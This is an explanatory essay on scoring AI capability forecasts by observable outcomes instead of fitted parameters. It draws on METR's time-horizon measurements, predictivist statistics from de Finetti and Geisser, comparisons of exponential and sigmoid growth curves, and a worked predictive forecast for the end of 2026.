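# Scoring AI Forecasts on Observable Outcomes Rather Than Model Parameters

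## What it means to judge a forecast by parameters or by outcomes

An AI forecast is a prediction about the progress or effects of artificial intelligence, such as how soon AI systems will manage a certain kind of work or how high they will score on a test next year. Forecasters often make these predictions by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. They can then report a parameter of the curve, such as its growth rate, or the probabilities of outcomes that people will be able to look up later. The two are easy to confuse because forecasters use the growth rate to calculate the probabilities, but they differ in how people can find out that the forecaster was wrong. Statisticians were arguing over that difference long before anyone fitted curves to AI progress.

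One widely discussed curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Turned towards the future, the finding can take two forms:

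> AI time horizons double every seven months.

> The best AI measured on date D will have a time horizon between X and Y hours, with 80% probability.

When date D arrives, anyone can score the second statement by looking up the longest horizon METR has published and checking whether it lies between X and Y. Scoring the first requires a statistician, who has to choose which systems to count, how far back the series goes and which of several candidate curve shapes to fit, then rerun the fit and compare the new doubling time with the old one.

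The new doubling time will almost certainly differ. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, gives roughly 3.6 months for METR's update of November 2026. A defender of "every seven months" can say that it described the average since 2019, which a few fast years shift only slowly, while a critic can say that growth sped up and the extrapolation failed. Neither has to concede, because the original claim did not include the period over which it should hold.

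In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of the second kind, predicting the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record was then about five hours and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. This forecast gave a 60% probability to the range from 15 to 40 hours.

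Within weeks, METR estimated a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Faisal's account of the November update puts recent models at about one human working week. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month, so a week is about 38 hours, which is just inside the top of the January range and far below the March guess. The dispute is now only about the year-end figure, but a rounded, secondhand estimate so close to the top of the range can't settle it, and the year still has some weeks left.

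### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a second or two. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

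METR first had people do the tasks. It hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow worker does not dominate it. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, METR's researchers estimated the time.

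Then the AI systems try. Kwa and colleagues ran each one about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as human times rise, and for each system they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to describe the fall:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, while $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each system. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's model o3, the fitted horizon was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. With a factor of five, o3 would have an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes and, by the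 symmetry of the curve, would succeed in only 20% of its attempts at tasks of about nine hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its figures, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. Success rates can also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

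The doubling time comes from a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line through the points:

$$\log h = a + b \times \text{date}$$

A quantity that grows exponentially makes a straight line on such a plot, and its doubling time is $\log 2 / b$. The regression gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in early 2025, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years, or one roughly every 190 days. The regression's estimate is a little longer because it uses all the systems in the series, not only the first and last.

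To obtain the interval, they resampled the tasks and runs in their data 10,000 times and repeated the calculation on each sample. The interval therefore covers chance variation in which tasks and runs they used. Resampling old data can't measure the separate uncertainty about whether growth will continue as before.

### Parameters, latent quantities and outcomes

METR's procedure starts with runs, in which people record whether an AI system passes or fails a task. A *latent quantity* is something that people infer from such observations through a model. A time horizon is a latent quantity, since people can't observe it in any single run. A *parameter* is a number inside a statistical model that people estimate from data and never see directly. The slope $b$ is a parameter, and so is the doubling time that follows from it. Strictly, the fitted $h$ is also a parameter of the logistic curve,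 so the two terms overlap somewhat.

An *observable outcome* is an event or measurement that people can check on a stated date by a stated procedure. The second form of the claim doesn't easily fit this definition, because it is about a horizon, which is a latent quantity. Forecasters usually get around this by forecasting the number that METR publishes. Publication is an event, and anyone can check what the page showed on the day. The number is still an estimate, and other analysts would calculate it differently. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits new models to METR's own data. But a forecaster can allow for METR's usual methods, as people allow for a statistics agency's methods when they forecast an official unemployment rate.

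A forecasting question's *resolution* is the official decision on how it turned out, and vague wording makes that decision harder. METR does not promise to test every notable system. After its May 2026 update, its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon. In March it had corrected an analysis mistake that affected its measurements, and in May it added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. "The best AI on date D" is therefore a poor question. "The highest 50% horizon shown on METR's page on date D, ignoring later corrections" is better, though it still needs a rule for when METR gives no number.

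The forecaster should supply a *predictive distribution*, which assigns probabilities to every possible value of a future observation. Cotra's three figures are points on such a distribution. The doubling time alone is not a predictive distribution, even with its confidence interval, because the interval measures only uncertainty about the slope of the line, not how far the next system may fall above or below it.

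One outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster's probabilities were good, because the answer should fall outside a range given 60% two times in five. It takes many forecasts to assess *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the ranges to which a forecaster gives 80% should contain the answer. A doubling time alone cannot be checked this way because it does not assign a probability to any event.

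### The statistical case for observables

The view that statistical inference should concern things people can observe is much older than AI forecasting. Its central figure is Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found modern Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a description of someone's information. As Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, de Finetti held that people assign probabilities to observable events, and to parameters only as an intermediate step in predicting future observations from past ones.

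For example, a textbook analysis of a bent coin would begin by letting $\theta$ be the coin's unknown probability of heads. De Finetti began with a judgement about the tosses themselves, that their order carries no information. Heads-heads-tails is then as probable as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same probability.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. A forecaster who treats the tosses as independent cannot learn from them, since ten heads in a row would not change the forecast for the eleventh toss. Under exchangeability, the forecast can change, but it can depend only on how many heads have come up, not on when they came up.

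An old rule of this kind, due to Laplace, gives heads a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses. Before any toss it gives 1/2, after one head 2/3, after two heads 3/4. Multiplying the forecasts step by step gives the probability of each whole sequence (H for heads, T for tails):

| Sequence | First toss | Second toss | Third toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H, T | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
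| H, T, H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| T, H, H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The individual forecasts differ and the products agree, as exchangeability requires. Nothing in the table refers to the coin's bias. De Finetti's representation theorem proves that one can always bring a bias in. If a sequence of tosses is exchangeable however long it runs, then the probability of any particular series with $r$ heads in $n$ tosses has the form

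$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{\,r}(1-\theta)^{\,n-r}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

It is as if someone had first drawn a bias $\theta$ at random from a distribution $\pi$ and then tossed a coin with that bias $n$ times. When $\pi$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the integral for two heads and a tail is 1/12, as before. The parameter is useful because it summarizes a whole tree of forecasts in one formula. It is also the share of heads in an endless run of tosses. But nobody drew this coin at random from a set of coins with different biases. Fortini and Petrone make the same point with an urn of coloured balls. The urn has one fixed composition, and the distribution over possible compositions describes what the observer knows.

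A series of time horizons is not exchangeable, because shuffling the release dates would destroy the trend. A forecaster who extends a fitted line instead judges, roughly, that the deviations from the line are exchangeable, so that next year's systems will scatter around it as earlier ones did. That judgement is about future measurements, and the forecaster uses the slope to express it. It can turn out wrong even if the slope still describes 2019 to 2025 well. Kwa and colleagues already found o3 lying above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

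The American statistician Seymour Geisser argued in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975) that statisticians put too much emphasis on estimating parameters and too little on predicting observations. When a client brings a loosely framed question about data, the statistician recasts it as a question about parameters, "even when the parameters are completely artificial constructs". Geisser thought this habit survived partly because it was safe, since no observation can show that an estimate of something unobservable is bad. Someone who predicts observations can be shown to be wrong by the next measurement, or by a client who secretly holds back part of the data to check the predictions.

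Geisser's own method, predictive sample reuse, applies the client's trick systematically. The analyst leaves out some of the observations, predicts them from the others, repeats this for different omissions, and sets the constants in the prediction formula to whatever values make the average error smallest. The analyst chooses these constants only for prediction and doesn't claim that they are the true values of anything.

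A precise estimate of a parameter can mislead, as a small calculation in the report shows. Take $N$ independent measurements from a bell curve with variance 1. The error in estimating the curve's mean has variance $1/N$, while the error in predicting the next measurement has variance $1 + 1/N$. With 100 measurements, these are 0.01 and 1.01. More data would drive the first towards zero and leave the second almost unchanged. Similarly, someone could estimate the slope of METR's line to within a few days and still make a large error in predicting the next system.

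Geisser accepted some quantities called parameters as targets of prediction. One was the speed of light, which people can measure, with error. Another was the total of a finite population when only a sample has been seen, because someone could in principle observe the rest. By that standard, an AI system's success rate on a fixed list of tasks is a proper target. A time horizon is a doubtful case, and the doubling time of a fitted trend looks like the kind of parameter Geisser wanted to demote.

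Billheimer (2019), in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility*, revived the argument during the debate over scientific results that other laboratories could not repeat. Billheimer calls the usual practice of testing and estimating parameters "noble, but misguided", and says parameters exist only as "convenient indices of hypothetical distributions". A laboratory that repeats an experiment sees new observations, not parameters, so the original researchers would help it more by predicting what it should observe. A later experiment can then corroborate or refute those predictions. Billheimer would also use the predictive probability as a standard measure of a finding's reliability, whether or not anyone repeats the experiment.

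### The case for parameters

Many statisticians think this goes too far. In *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Leo challenged readers to name any aim of statistical inference that can't be restated as prediction. Gelman replied that parameters matter even to someone who cares only about prediction, because they can carry over to new settings where a pattern in the old data cannot. One reader gave the example of estimating the number of bacteria in a solution by diluting it tenfold several times and counting what grows on a plate. The original number of bacteria is the model's unknown parameter, but it is also a real quantity in a test tube. Another reader mentioned dropping balls in a vacuum chamber to find the acceleration due to gravity. Geisser could have accepted both examples, since each concerns a physical quantity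 that people can measure in other ways. They still show that a parameter may describe a real mechanism and not just be a bookkeeping device.

Some people see METR's doubling time that way, and they have evidence. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues had also said they were more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon. The slope is less affected because the errors are shared across models. If the tasks are unusually hard for AI systems, every horizon comes out too short by a similar factor, which lowers the whole line on a logarithmic plot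 without changing its slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats the clarity of the trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

On this view, the slope is the reliable part of METR's work, and any single published horizon is a noisy measurement. A forecaster scored only on that measurement could predict the growth of AI correctly and still score badly because of which tasks METR happened to choose. The argument assumes that some steady process in AI development produces the doubling. If so, the doubling rate should also hold on tasks METR never used, which is the property Gelman had in mind.

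## How different growth curves fit the same AI data

A single doubling time can describe a trend only if the trend is exponential. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend in time horizons is exponential by comparing three curves. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every year, and an exponential curve multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year. A hyperbolic curve keeps accelerating until it reaches infinity on a definite date. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the 12 frontier models of 2019 to 2025 poorly. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of at least 0.96), with the exact share depending on the data and method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives METR's R² as 0.98.

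An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Horizons grew more than three-thousandfold between GPT-2 and o3, and with a rise that large, a straight line on a logarithmic plot accounts for most of the variation even if the true path bends. Suppose the growth rate had tripled over those six years, rising evenly, and METR had measured evenly spaced models without error. If the six years count as one unit of time $x$, the logarithm of the horizon could follow

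$$y = x + x^2$$

The slope of this curve rises from 1 to 3. The best straight line through it has a slope of 2 and an R² of 60/61, or about 0.98. If that line gave a doubling time of seven months, the true doubling time would have been 14 months at the start and under five months at the end, and forecasts made by extending the line would be too low from the start. A plot of the line's errors would show the bend if the data had no noise, but the bend is easy to miss with 12 noisy points.

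METR's data showed signs of faster growth in 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 for the whole series, but Kwa and colleagues had too few models to tell whether the difference was noise. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* treats the speedup as real, with growth rising from about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) to about tenfold since (doubling every 3.6 months). The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

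Kwa and colleagues gave a reason to expect something like the hyperbolic curve in the long run. An AI that could do half of the tasks human experts can do, however long the tasks are, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

### Why METR did not fit an S-shaped curve

Growth might also slow down. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling:

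$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma\big(\delta\,(t - t_0)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling and $\delta$ sets the steepness. The date $t_0$ is the inflection point, when the horizon is gaining the most minutes per year. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the horizon at that date is exactly half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{h'(t)}{h(t)} = \delta\left(1 - \frac{h(t)}{\gamma}\right)$$

A horizon at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows 1% more slowly than a pure exponential, and a horizon at 10% of its ceiling grows 10% more slowly. At 110 minutes, o3's horizon would be at 10% of a ceiling of about 18 hours. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time was too wide to reveal a 10% slowdown, so the data in early 2025 could hardly distinguish growth that would level off at 18 hours from growth that would never level off.

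A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling matches an exponential as closely as one likes, so METR can't literally be right that the logistic is a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. METR's other objection is stronger. When all the data lie on the left side of the curve, small changes in them can produce wildly different ceilings. Kwa and colleagues concluded that it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They preferred the exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters, and they expected curves with more parameters to overfit by following the noise in 12 data points. Avoiding overfitting is a sensible reason to choose a simple curve, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

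### Four curves through one set of results

A Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried four curves on a newer version of METR's data. Its author used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In the standard version, the probability that model $m$ succeeds at task $i$ is

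$$p = \sigma\big(a_i\,(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount that differs from task to task.

Ability is then modeled as a function of release date. If ability rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially, because difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a task takes. If ability follows a quadratic curve, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can curve up or down, and a saturating curve levels off.

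To compare the four, the author used leave-one-out scores. These estimate how much probability a model would give to each result after learning from all the others, and add up the logarithms. The totals differed by at most about six points, a gap the author regards as too small to choose between the curves. But a left-out result usually has neighbours from the same months, so this test mostly rewards a curve for filling gaps. It says little about how well the curve continues past the last data point, where the four part ways:

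| Curve for ability | One-month horizon: mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

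The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it to estimate when AI could automate coding. A 125-year horizon is 1,500 times as long as a one-month horizon, a difference of about ten and a half doublings. The linear curve takes 46 months to complete these doublings, at a steady rate of about 4.3 months each. The quadratic curve takes 25 months, an average of about 2.4 months each. The mean dates are only ten months apart for the one-month threshold, but more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year threshold.

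The data did count against growth slower than exponential, which the power law allows but its fit did not support. A fifth curve reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data did not move the estimate of that date from where the author's prior assumptions had put it. On the choice of curve, the author concludes, "Your priors rule here." The author also admits that the intervals in the table are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

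A METR researcher objected in the comments that the main analysis left out METR's oldest models, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author refitted all four curves to the full data, their scores were within about three points of one another, though no single smooth curve fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on which measure is plotted. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's graph, noted that o3 scored 66% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon roughly tripled. A METR employee replied that the trend in time horizons is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and models' raw scores on them improve at a roughly steady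 rate. The employee added that the logistic curve METR fits for each model isn't the cause, since other curves produce the same trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accepts that METR's measure probably grows exponentially, but argues that horizons measured relative to human reliability grow even faster, on a hyperbolic curve. Part of its evidence is the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters.

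### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted the logistic curve that METR had declined to fit, using data on 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible. They presented this as a correction to METR, which they believed had found an inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues' appendix on alternative curves gives no such estimate and explains why they did not make one.

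The sigmoid fitted much better by mean squared error, which was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. Given the size of the horizons, these figures must be in squared minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

Much of the difference comes from how each group fitted its curve. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR had minimized squared errors in its logarithm. Under METR's method, predicting double the true horizon adds the same error for every model. Under Ge and colleagues' method, it adds about 0.001 to the total for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, and almost 19,000 for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes. The early models therefore had almost no effect on the sigmoid's fit, but they did affect the exponential's. Ge and colleagues call the comparison "not fair" for this reason. The comparison was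 also entirely in-sample, meaning they graded each curve on the data used to choose it, and their sigmoid had three parameters while METR's exponential had two.

An inflection point is a parameter, but if it is in the past, it limits future measurements, because the curve's ceiling is twice the horizon at that date. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 3 hours 26 minutes. Using Kwa and colleagues' higher figure for o3 raises the ceiling to 3 hours 40 minutes. Even if the curve had already reached GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in June, two months before its release, the ceiling would be only 4 hours 34 minutes.

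In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the ceiling implied by the sigmoid. That estimate alone could not refute the sigmoid, because its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR (2026) had moved to a larger task suite in January, but it said the estimates for existing models had changed only "somewhat". The working week that Faisal reports for November, about 38 hours, is roughly eleven times the implied ceiling.

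The measurements rule out this particular sigmoid but not sigmoids in general, because a defender can refit the curve with a later inflection point. If the horizon is now 38 hours and has not yet passed halfway to its ceiling, the ceiling would be at least 76 hours. Someone could refit the curve after every new record and always have an S-curve that fits. Comparing each version's predictions with later measurements would prevent this. Ge and colleagues similarly wrote that researchers should check which models had forecast progress more accurately as data came in.

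### The model with two sigmoids

Ge and colleagues put forward a second, more elaborate model, which needs a separate test. They split an AI model's horizon into a base capability, which comes mainly from larger models and more data, and a reasoning capability, which comes from training models to work through problems step by step:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, h_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \gamma_2\, h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

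Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning part applies only to models trained for reasoning. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, horizons kept growing quickly because reasoning improved rapidly as growth in base capability slowed. Growth would then stop without another breakthrough of the same size, and they left the question of whether one would come to people who know the field.

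They also proved a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies several identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, the growth rate drops by a step at each inflection point. So the theorem explains how growth could look roughly exponential for a long time, but not why it sped up after 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because the reasoning part switches on with the first reasoning models.

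The evidence for this model was weak. Its mean squared error was 203.69, lower than METR's 339.93, but Ge and colleagues also tried a version with two exponentials, which had an error of 2,874.67. The two-exponential version becomes METR's curve if $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so the best curve of this form can hardly have a larger error than METR's. Its error was eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pass-or-fail results of individual tasks but calculated its error on horizons. The errors in their table therefore partly reflect how they fitted each curve.

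The two-sigmoid model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so earlier measurements could show that both were wrong but could not favour one over the other. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about seven hours in early July, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. The two-sigmoid model should have flattened after July. If its base part had nearly levelled off, its total could at most double from the June inflection point, to roughly 14 hours. November's horizon of a working week is well above that too. Adding a third sigmoid for a newer technique would rescue the general idea, but someone would have to say in advance when its growth should level off.

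### Which curves the 2026 measurements rule out

The same test applies to the exponentials. Each projection below starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and runs to 20 November 2026, the date of METR's latest update. Two of the doubling times are Kwa and colleagues' figures for 2019 to 2025 and for 2024 alone, and the third is the estimate from the Bayesian reanalysis.

| Curve | Implied horizon on 20 November 2026 |
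|---|---|
| Sigmoid with its inflection point on 6 June 2025 | under 3.5 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 207 days | 11 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 143 days | 22 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.3 months | 28 hours |
| Reported | about 38 hours |

All four forecasts are too low, but measurement error could explain some of the misses. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.65 times the lower end of its interval. If errors are still that large, the true value behind the 38-hour estimate could be as low as 14 hours. The sigmoid's forecast would still be far too low and the 207-day exponential's slightly too low, but the other two remain possible.

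Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to six years of data, with a doubling time of 207 days and an excellent R². Its central estimate put the one-month horizon in mid-2029. They also considered a faster trend based only on 2024 and 2025, which put the one-month horizon in 2027, with some chance of late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on seven models. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate Faisal reports, AI would go from 38 hours to METR's 167-hour month by about July 2027. The faster trend now looks closer to the truth, even though it was noisier and used less data.

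It is much harder to tell a fast exponential from a curve that is still accelerating. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. But METR could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, so both curves could fit the results. Kinniment and colleagues have since added the November measurements, which are too few to tell the curves apart.

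In the Bayesian reanalysis, the intervals of the linear, quadratic and power-law curves all include March to October 2028, so if AI reaches the one-month horizon in that period, the date would not distinguish between them. An earlier arrival would count against the linear curve. If AI has not reached the horizon by June 2029, all three will have failed, and only the saturating curve will be left of the four.

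## From a growth curve to a forecast that can be scored

An exponential curve with a fixed doubling time gives a single horizon for each future date. To turn the curve into a forecast, someone has to work out how probable the other horizons are. Statisticians do this with the predictive integral:

$$p(y \mid \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta$$

Here $y$ is the future observation, such as the figure METR's page will show on a certain day, and the data are the results so far. $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. For a straight line on a logarithmic plot, these are the line's level, its slope and the typical size of deviations from it. $p(\theta \mid \text{data})$ is the plausibility of each combination of parameters given the data, and $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of each future figure if that combination is correct. The integral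 averages $p(y \mid \theta)$ over every combination, weighting each by its plausibility. The result, $p(y \mid \text{data})$, is the predictive distribution.

Forecasters usually approximate the integral by simulation. A computer draws one combination of parameters, uses it to generate one possible future figure, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecaster then sorts the simulated figures and reads off the percentiles.

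### A worked forecast for the end of 2026

Suppose that on 31 January 2026 a forecaster wanted to predict the record horizon at the end of the year. The forecaster would first fix the question, date and source by defining the record as the highest 50% horizon on METR's page on 31 December, ignoring later corrections. The rule about corrections can matter a lot. On 29 January, METR's move to its larger task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, and the March correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

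Next, the forecaster needs plausible parameter values. METR's January update put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives almost the same estimate, 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The simulation should draw the slope and the level together, because a steeper line through the same data also implies a higher horizon today. Drawing them separately would pair steep slopes with low current horizons too often and make the forecast too narrow. To keep the arithmetic short, this example starts from METR's revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, instead of a fitted level.

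The forecaster then runs the curve forward. With a doubling time of $d$ months, a horizon grows by a factor of $2^{n/d}$ in $n$ months. Over twelve months, that gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings | Growth factor | Horizon, starting from 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months | 3.2 | 9.5 | 51 hours |
| 4.3 months | 2.8 | 6.9 | 37 hours |
| 5.1 months | 2.4 | 5.1 | 27 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 18 hours |

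The doubling time at the slow end of the interval (5.1 months) is only 38% longer than at the fast end (3.7 months), but the resulting horizons differ by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 6.4 after three.

The example assumes twelve months of growth, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, about 13 months before the deadline. Growth counts only up to the release of whichever model holds the record on 31 December, and the example assumes that this model comes out about a month before the deadline, with a standard deviation of one month. The timing is uncertain because companies release models at irregular intervals, and METR needs time to test them and promises only to update its page periodically.

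The forecaster must also allow for models that lie off the trend and for measurement error. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) wrote that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. It also found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times widened the intervals by a further 14%. The example gives the starting and final figures each a 95% range of a factor of two either way and treats their errors as independent. If METR uses mostly the same tasks in December, the errors will partly cancel and this allowance will be too large.

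One allowance covers both scatter and measurement error because METR's published horizons already include both. Adding measurement error to the horizons' measured scatter around the trend would count that error twice. A fuller simulation would also generate several models and keep the highest estimate, since the question is about the highest estimate. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, typically by about a third for three equally capable models with independent errors of this size.

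The table below adds these sources of uncertainty one at a time. Its last row gives a 50% chance to the long-run trend, which has a doubling time of seven months.

| Uncertainty included | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 hours | 37 hours | 37 hours |
| Doubling time | 32 | 37 | 42 |
| Also release date | 31 | 37 | 45 |
| Also scatter and measurement error | 23 | 37 | 59 |
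| Also a 50% chance of the seven-month trend | 14 | 25 | 45 |

### Why the best estimate is not enough

A forecaster who plugs the best estimate of the doubling time into the formula treats it as certain. The cost of doing so depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. The variance of the logarithm of the outcome has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\log y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[\log y \mid \theta]\big)$$

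All of these are calculated given the data. The term after the plus sign comes from uncertainty about the parameters, and plugging in a best estimate of them sets it to zero. In the example, before mixing in the slower trend, uncertainty about the doubling time accounts for 8% of the variance after one year. Its contribution grows with the square of time, so its share rises to about 45% after three years and 69% after five.

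Over one year, the worse mistake is to report only the range implied by the doubling time. That would give a 60% range of 32 to 42 hours. Once the example includes release dates, scatter and measurement error, the probability that the answer falls in that range is only 19%.

The choice of trend can matter even more. METR's January update gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. From the same starting point, a year of growth at these rates leads to about 19, 37 and 92 hours. The interval around any one doubling time does not cover this spread, because it is valid only if that set of models is the right guide to next year.

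To include the disagreement, the forecaster assigns a weight to each trend or curve shape and draws that share of the simulated figures from it. The weights are a judgement, and stating them lets other people see how much the forecast depends on them. The Bayesian reanalysis gives the example of someone who expects faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and power-law curves. For a 125-year horizon, that gives a mean date of March 2030. Moving half the weight to the linear curve would delay the mean to May 2031.

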